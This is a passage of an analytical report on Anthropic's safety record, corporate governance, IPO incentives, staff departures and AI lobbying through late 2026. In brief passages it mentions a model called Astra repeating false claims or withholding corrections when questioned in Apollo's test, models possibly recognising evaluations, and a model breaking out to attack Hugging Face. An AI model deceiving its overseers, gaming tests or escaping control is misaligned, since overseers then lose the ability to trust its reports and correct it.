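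Reviewers can doubt a company's method and still accept its conclusion that a model poses little risk. A model may pose little risk because it is well aligned, or because it isn't yet capable enough to do lasting damage. Reviewers can be fairly confident that a model lacks that capability without trusting the company's argument that it is well aligned. But for a much more capable model, only good alignment would still be a reason to expect little risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept that Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low-risk without changing their minds about more capable models later.

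METR had earlier found a similar gap between argument and conclusion in Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The threshold is of limited use as a warning if Anthropic and its reviewers can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

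METR had much more access for the November review, including to extensive private data. In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible worry in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

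The Risk Report also revealed a failure of execution. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological-weapons classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A company known for its care can therefore overlook a basic safeguard for eleven months, which is a problem for a theory that depends on excellent execution. The lapse doesn't show that the method itself is inadequate, because the classifiers weren't running on those conversations.

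Some insiders doubt that the industry has that quality. David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk, so his complaint is about ordinary carelessness. Mowshowitz rates Anthropic's culture higher, but says many people there expect to muddle through because they are better at execution than their rivals.

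### Can AI systems do the safety research?

Amodei's side also has evidence that the methods are improving. In an August 2026 study, AI systems acting as automated researchers reduced all ten of the alignment failures they worked on. If such results hold more widely, safety research could speed up along with capabilities instead of falling further behind. This would weaken the critics' claim that people will run out of time to solve the problem, and strengthen Anthropic's original argument that safety research needs full access to frontier models, since the best automated researchers will probably be frontier models.

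The result doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, however. People already knew about the ten targeted failures and could measure them. The critics are most worried about failures that nobody has noticed, or that appear only once a system is capable enough to resist correction. Reducing a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it. And a lower measured rate can mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at recognising the test, so automated research has the same weaknesses as the tests it uses.

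Developers would also have to trust the automated researcher. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra occasionally repeated its false claims when a person asked about them afterwards, or withheld a correction. Even if this is rare, it could happen many times in an automated laboratory, which might run millions of experiments. Defenders can reply that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so people could supervise work that they couldn't have done themselves. That is plausible for known failures that have good tests. But the two sides disagree about whether a method will work on a system more capable than the people checking it, and the reply is much less plausible there because nobody yet has a test for that.

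## Can Anthropic's governance put safety ahead of profit?

If nobody can yet show that the safety methods will work on much more capable systems, someone at Anthropic may one day have to hold back a very profitable model on uncertain evidence. Anthropic says it designed its corporate structure for such decisions. Critics think the structure leaves these decisions to the people with the strongest reasons to release the model.

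### What the law asks of the directors

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to balance its public purpose, its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so directors may give up profit for safety but don't have to. Only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

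Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its corporate form permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't give them a reason to, or make them accountable to the public. In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't profit from a successful launch.

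### Who elects the board

Anthropic set out the current terms in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. The company has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven founders run | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
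| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with a limit on one seat | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Almost none | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to use their Class F share, so any four of them can settle an ordinary shareholder vote. They can also vote the roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares that Financial Express lists under their names, a figure that includes some stock options.

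The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on one director whom the Trust can't choose alone. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

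Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires such a committee to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic avoids this rule because it counts as a "controlled company", and has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the Trust can elect most of the board, so the Trust's power on paper has allowed a founder to join the committee that limits that power.

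Suppose the Trust's three directors want to delay a model and the three whom the founders helped elect want to release it. The seventh director then has the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead, and the Trust can't replace the director without the committee's consent. The Trust can win such a vote only with the support of a director the founders' side has accepted.

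But if outside investors demanded a risky launch and the founders refused, the investors could do very little, because they can't outvote the founders and have no say over the Trust's directors. Anthropic's structure therefore protects safety much better against outside investors than against the founders.

### What shareholders can change

Before the listing, critics worried mainly about large investors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. As a failsafe, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent. Some critics imagined Amazon and Google using this failsafe, or an activist investor buying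 enough shares to replace the management with people who cared only about profit.

The new structure makes both much less likely, because the partners' shares carry almost no votes and the founders hold a majority of the rest. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This may favour people who care about the mission, but their pledges are also worth more when the share price is high.

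The founders' special share expires once most of them have left. The Trust would then have the largest say in the company, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the share to expire well after the date by which Anthropic expects "the singularity", meaning runaway AI progress. If he is right, the Trust will gain this power too late for the decisions Anthropic created it for.

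### Is the Trust weak, or just quiet?

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, made the fullest case against these bodies in late 2025, before the filing. He argued that Anthropic makes decisions based on its need to raise money and keep up with rivals, regardless of what is in its formal documents. He cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the hope of future investment from Gulf states could give those investors "some soft power". Amodei planned to take what money he could without conditions and refuse if the investors asked for more, but Samin doubted that he would refuse.

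Samin also complained that Anthropic published details about the trustees and directors only after outsiders asked for them, and that even some employees didn't know how much power the Trust had. He thought a private agreement with investors might prevent the Trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. People familiar with the leadership's thinking told him that the written safety commitments had little to do with how the leaders made decisions. That would be a very serious charge if confirmed, but his sources are anonymous.

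The filing answered part of the complaint about secrecy, since anyone can now read who elects whom, but it didn't make the Trust much stronger. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds in the prospectus no direct power to dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust couldn't remove the chief executive "or any other employee". It would have to work through the board.

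Anthropic regards this indirectness as a strength. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft and employees who owned valuable shares. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap she thought it could happen at Anthropic, though she praised the company for thinking about such risks.

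Israel was reassuring people who feared a sudden dismissal, but a critic may fear that nobody can dismiss the chief executive when it matters. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, but it had to reverse the decision because employees with money at stake threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees also have money at stake, so even a Trust with direct power over the chief executive might need their support to use it.

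Critics also question whether the people on these bodies know enough about AI risk. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Samin found no evidence that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the Trust put on the board, cares much about catastrophic risk from AI. As a drug company executive, Narasimhan does know about holding back a product until the safety data are good enough. But these directors will often depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

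### Has the Trust ever changed a decision?

Anthropic could answer many of these doubts with one good example of a launch, contract or policy that turned out differently because the trustees objected. Neither its description of the Trust nor the coverage of its share sale includes one. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, but Mowshowitz, in his summary of the list, doesn't credit any of them to the Trust.

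The trustees may have influenced some of those decisions in private, or agreed with the company often enough that they never needed to object. But the early record suggests that the Trust was slow to use even its undisputed powers. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post, the Trust had not replaced two trustees who left in December and April, and had not filled an empty board seat.

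The current RSP may eventually provide better evidence, because the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models. If the trustees ever rejected such a report and disclosed the decision, outsiders would learn that the Trust can refuse approval.

### What the share sale did to the incentives

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its record initial public offering raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

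Anthropic has warned investors that it might put other things ahead of their returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the draft filing that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The warnings make it harder for investors to object later if Anthropic chooses safety, but they don't oblige it to do so.

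Public shareholders can't remove Anthropic's leadership, so the pressure to release models comes mainly from other sources, such as its cloud computing bills. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized. If sales stopped growing, the cloud payments alone would take between two thirds and nearly all of its revenue. Anthropic therefore needs to keep increasing sales, which it does by releasing better models.

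However, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the average cloud payments for two to three years without any revenue. It could easily survive delaying one model by several months, but investors would see the effect of such a delay in its quarterly results. Mowshowitz called the third quarter's growth poor, although revenue had risen 45% in three months.

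Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. This weakens their personal reward for a high share price, but a founder whose stake rose by $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. The pledge also gives founders a charitable reason to want the price to rise. A founder who plans to spend the money on AI safety or global health could sincerely believe that a profitable launch does good both directly and through the donations it funds.

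Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a public benefit fund. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test of the company's commitment will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A cautious decision could now also mean less money for the charities the founders support.

### What departing staff said

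Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* quotes him as saying that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He thought they kept developing it because they hadn't "internalized" the risks or because they felt "locked in a race" with people they trusted less.

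*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. It is unusual for a senior employee to agree publicly with such a charge weeks before a share sale. His reply suggests that people at Anthropic can speak frankly, but also that doing so had not produced a solution.

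ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't immediately comment, though it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He described many former colleagues as "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He said they felt trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped.

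Benton said his warning was "not about one particular company", and thought Anthropic had avoided an accident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He didn't mention the Trust or the board. He wanted stricter reporting of accidents, minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent checks that companies meet them. If competition is the main problem, as he believes, a better board at Anthropic would have only a limited effect, because careful directors would still face rivals who release first.

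People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff, and some researchers have left other companies for Anthropic. Jan Leike, for example, joined in 2024 after leaving OpenAI over safety. But Coxon and Benton had seen Anthropic from the inside, and they gave up jobs there, so money is unlikely to have motivated what they said.

### The secret agreements

Anthropic had offered some departing employees severance agreements that forbade them to disparage the company or reveal that the ban existed. OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them. Anthropic acted publicly only in July, after Oliver Habryka disclosed that it had them too.

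Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, replied that Anthropic had recognised that even its narrow use of these clauses conflicted with its mission, and was removing them. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, that the company would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns, and that it regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this last claim "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen explicitly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had been explicit and said Anthropic had since released him from it.

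Anthropic fixed the problem but described it inaccurately. Nanda's account makes it hard to call his agreement unclear. While the clauses were in force, outsiders couldn't know who had signed, so silence from former staff was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

### Does the safety field depend on Anthropic?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", and that researchers and organisations hold back from criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. It expects the founders' donations to strengthen this effect. CAIS is a party to the dispute because it led the MisAnthropic Statement.

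CAIS overstates the claim about funding. Jaan Tallinn also funds AI safety work, and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation has long been one of the field's largest funders. But both men were early investors in Anthropic, so even money from outside the company has come from people who could profit from its success. Career ties are also easy to find. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR before he joined Anthropic, and Benton has now moved from Anthropic to METR.

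These ties give people a reason to stay quiet, but they don't show that people do, and nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to publish. METR and researchers at GovAI have both criticised Anthropic publicly, but METR depends on the company for access to its models and data, which gives Anthropic a kind of leverage that grants don't.

CAIS also offers a more innocent explanation for the shortage of criticism: most people in the field assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, so gentler treatment might reflect a better record. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare what the same organisations wrote when OpenAI and Anthropic took similar steps, such as weakening a promise to pause, and check whether the groups that hope for Anthropic money criticised Anthropic less harshly.

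## Does Anthropic's lobbying match its warnings?

A board can restrain only its own company, so Anthropic has long argued that governments must set rules for its rivals as well. Critics compare the rules it asks for with the dangers it describes. Some say it asks for too little and others say it asks for too much, but both groups say its motive is to protect its business.

### California's SB 1047

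In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. The bill covered models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have to set up safety procedures before training such a model and assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee them.

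In July Anthropic replied with a letter headed "Support If Amended". The company wanted the state to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, so that companies would take precautions because they would be held responsible for a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists other requests, including abolishing the new division, dropping identity checks on large customers of cloud companies, and penalising violations only if they led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

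This kind of deterrence is weakest against the largest harms, because no company can pay for them. Suppose a launch would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the launch is a bad idea. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it gains by launching. A rule that the state can enforce before any harm occurs doesn't depend on how much the company can pay.

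In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained his "mixed feelings" about the bill. Anthropic had learned from its own Responsible Scaling Policy that requirements which turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Laws are also harder to rewrite than company policies. This is a fair objection to detailed instructions from a regulator, but it doesn't explain why a company that ignored its own safety plan should escape any penalty until the danger was imminent.

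Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted, and told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that his August amendments took its concerns into account. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the new version removed the division and limited enforcement before harm occurs, but let another state agency set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic (2024) still objected to the agency having that power in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. According to ThePrint, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this".

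Anthropic's response to the bill was lukewarm, though friendlier than the rest of the industry's. Google and Meta raised concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### State laws and the attempt to block them

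Anthropic took a clearer position in June 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. States that refused to comply would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband funding. The proposal was an extreme form of preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, because Congress offered no national rules in return. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names Meta and Andreessen Horowitz among the proposal's most aggressive supporters.

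Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He asked for a national law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and limit the risks. Mittelsteadt, one of two critics of the article quoted in the magazine Reason, favoured a national transparency law but thought fifty state versions would be a burden and might make models harder to understand. The other, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, said the real alternative to a light federal law was intrusive state regimes with audits, liability and even criminal penalties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

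That same month New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored it in the state senate, told TechCrunch that this criticism was wrong because he had written the bill to exclude smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, without mentioning the company's early doubts.

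The California law was SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. It left out the earlier bill's mandatory audits and relied on disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei has since claimed, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the law became. He didn't say in that reply which provisions Anthropic wanted.

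CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Anthropic's support followed the same pattern. It fully supported laws requiring reports that it already published, but gave only qualified support to the bill that would have had outsiders audit its decisions before a release. Amodei says transparency was the right first step while it was unclear what form the risks would take. By June 2026, he thought the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding regulation.

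### The draft bill of October 2026

Amodei compared the system he wanted with aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it can carry passengers. Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with his essay. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

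In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed circulating it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would review each company periodically. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

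In return, the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those rules make up most of what SB 53 and RAISE do. Calvin also found a provision that seemed designed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use.

Only the federal government could then stop a model, and it would have to clear several hurdles:

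1. The Commerce Department would have to identify a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
3. The department would have to show in detail why nothing less would prevent the harm, and the court would not defer to its judgement.
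4. A federal judge in Washington would have to agree, after considering the harm to the developer.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as fraud didn't count. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

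The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1% chance of escaping control within two years and killing a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, 200 times the threshold, but a judge could easily decide that the risk isn't imminent. Most of the catastrophic AI risk that Anthropic itself describes is uncertain in this way.

### What was wrong with it?

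Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected the first reactions to the draft. Calvin wrote that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, and that he felt "viscerally angry" reading parts of it. Nate Soares similarly said the bill would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened everyone. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of rules the government might enforce against it than of a lack of rules for everyone.

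In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any of them.

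Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. It gave evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer, but it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave regulators almost no power to write new rules. It also didn't require the government to license evaluators, so Bullock expected them to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. In July, his *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called an earlier Obernolte and Trahan draft the best federal framework yet, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

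Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for making the shutdown power weak, that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had recently faced this danger. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* describes how the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Friday evening in June. The administration blamed a jailbreak, which by his account consisted of asking Fable to fix insecure code. The models were unavailable for nearly three weeks.

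This explains why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. But a law could, as Mowshowitz proposes, let the government suspend a model at once and require a court to review the order within days. Fear of an unpredictable president is also a poor reason to take the same power away from the states.

### Anthropic's answer, and a different position in November

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that weekend in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. It left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. He promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators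 and in making sure a lab can shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

Cimino defended the casualty and damage figures by saying they came directly from California law. California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report, but Anthropic's draft also used them to determine when the government could act. A high threshold in a shutdown law could leave a dangerous model running, whereas in a reporting law it only leaves the public less informed.

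Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell far short of both figures. Cimino said the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks out and gains access to outside systems, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. He added that a court could halt a model's use inside a company, which Mowshowitz accepted as a big improvement on earlier proposals. But the attack alone might not have persuaded a judge to stop the model.

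Calvin later included the draft in his wider list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better and took responsibility. Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, that states should be free to go further "in most areas", and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile to the essay, lists its proposals for testing and for blocking models. The table compares these proposals with his June essay and the draft.

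| Question | June essay and framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, including automated AI research | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, in one of three areas | Unacceptable risk |
| Who decides? | The government, with protection against political favouritism | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
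| Who evaluates models? | An agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | An agency, or private bodies that it licenses |
| What happens to state laws? | They stand unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

The October draft was weaker than what Amodei called for publicly, both before and after it. It also left automated AI research off its list of reasons for blocking a model, a month after he had called for the industry to slow down partly because of that research. Cimino said this was because Anthropic had not yet worked out how to turn the newest ideas into law. That reason applies to pacing but not to automated research, which was already in the June essay.

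Politics may explain some of the difference. Mowshowitz objected to the draft partly because it seemed aimed at the last weeks of a Republican Congress, when a weak law would be easiest to pass. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the November essay appeared as Anthropic prepared for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may be tailoring its requests to what each Congress is likely to pass. Amodei's essay doesn't say which state laws fall outside "most areas", so a revised bill would help to show which explanation is right.

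### Do the warnings serve to shut out competitors?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that serve themselves instead of the public. A leaked draft of an executive order repeated the accusation the next month, blaming a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws like California's.

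Investors and advocates of faster development have since made the same charge about pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only rich, established companies could meet them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, as saying that rules written for labs with "armies of lawyers" would let those labs shut out newcomers. The Dossier argues that Anthropic and its critics in the safety movement both want to take power from ordinary people, and its alternative is open models, which anyone can download and run.

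The laws Anthropic has supported don't fit the claim about start-ups very well. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company like Argil would be exempt unless it grew enormously.

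The charge is stronger for a company that has just become large enough to qualify. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The research test could also apply to a well-funded new lab before it has sold anything. But $20 million is 2% of a $1 billion research budget, so it would be a nuisance rather than a barrier. Stricter rules could cost much more. A power to withdraw dangerous models would be especially awkward for companies that release open models, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

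Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted SB 1047, and Meta supported the ban on state laws, which is evidence against the claim that safety laws mainly protect large companies. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over these rivals, because it already published much of what the later laws required and would have less to change. Amodei gave a different reason for those laws in 2025, saying that companies might stop disclosing such information voluntarily as their models became more powerful. Either motive would lead Anthropic to support the laws, so its support doesn't show which motive it had.

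The harm a company suffers for its positions is better evidence of its motives, but the cause of that harm is hard to establish. Amodei says that backing SB 53 was "politically perilous", and Sacks's attack supports that claim. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in February and the June shutdown hurt the company far more. But the ban followed a dispute over military uses of Claude, and the administration gave other reasons for the shutdown, so neither shows how much Anthropic has suffered for supporting safety laws.

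The American Conservative also objects to the evaluators Amodei favours. It points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. These ties are real, though METR has publicly disputed some of Anthropic's conclusions. Licensing evaluators would reduce the problem by giving the government a say in who qualifies, but the October draft left it out.

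That draft fits Calvin's criticism better than Sacks's. Its most unusual provisions would have made it harder for the government to stop any frontier lab, including Anthropic's rivals, and would have overridden the state laws that Sacks disliked. A company trying to burden its competitors would have had little reason to write them. The draft is also a poor match for Le Pogam's other worry, that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who hold the off switch, because it put so many conditions on using the switch that safety advocates thought nobody could use it.

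### The dispute over "doomerism"

Anthropic may also influence what legislators consider reasonable before any bill exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described severe dangers from AI but told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought some of the people who had warned about AI had caused a backlash by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He wrote that government action would be necessary but should be as "surgical" as possible, because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

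Mowshowitz called "doomerism" a slur in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks companies and investors organised most of the backlash to protect their interests, and that the people Amodei criticised were mostly restrained. He conceded some mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and some proposed laws that would have covered models too small to be dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Amodei's essay didn't engage with the arguments of people who are more worried than Amodei. People can think catastrophe is very likely without being sensational, and criticising the most excitable of them doesn't answer the arguments of the careful ones.

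Amodei's use of the label matters because legislators may assume that the head of a company known for its warnings is as concerned as a reasonable person could be, so anyone who asks for more must be an extremist. Mowshowitz agrees that interventions should be surgical if they are still strong enough to work, but says Anthropic has used this argument against bills that were already surgical, including SB 1047. Nobody has measured how much Amodei's language has changed any legislator's view, and he has sometimes defended public concern about AI. In June he rejected the idea that AI merely needs better marketing, writing that people worry about it because "its risks are real".

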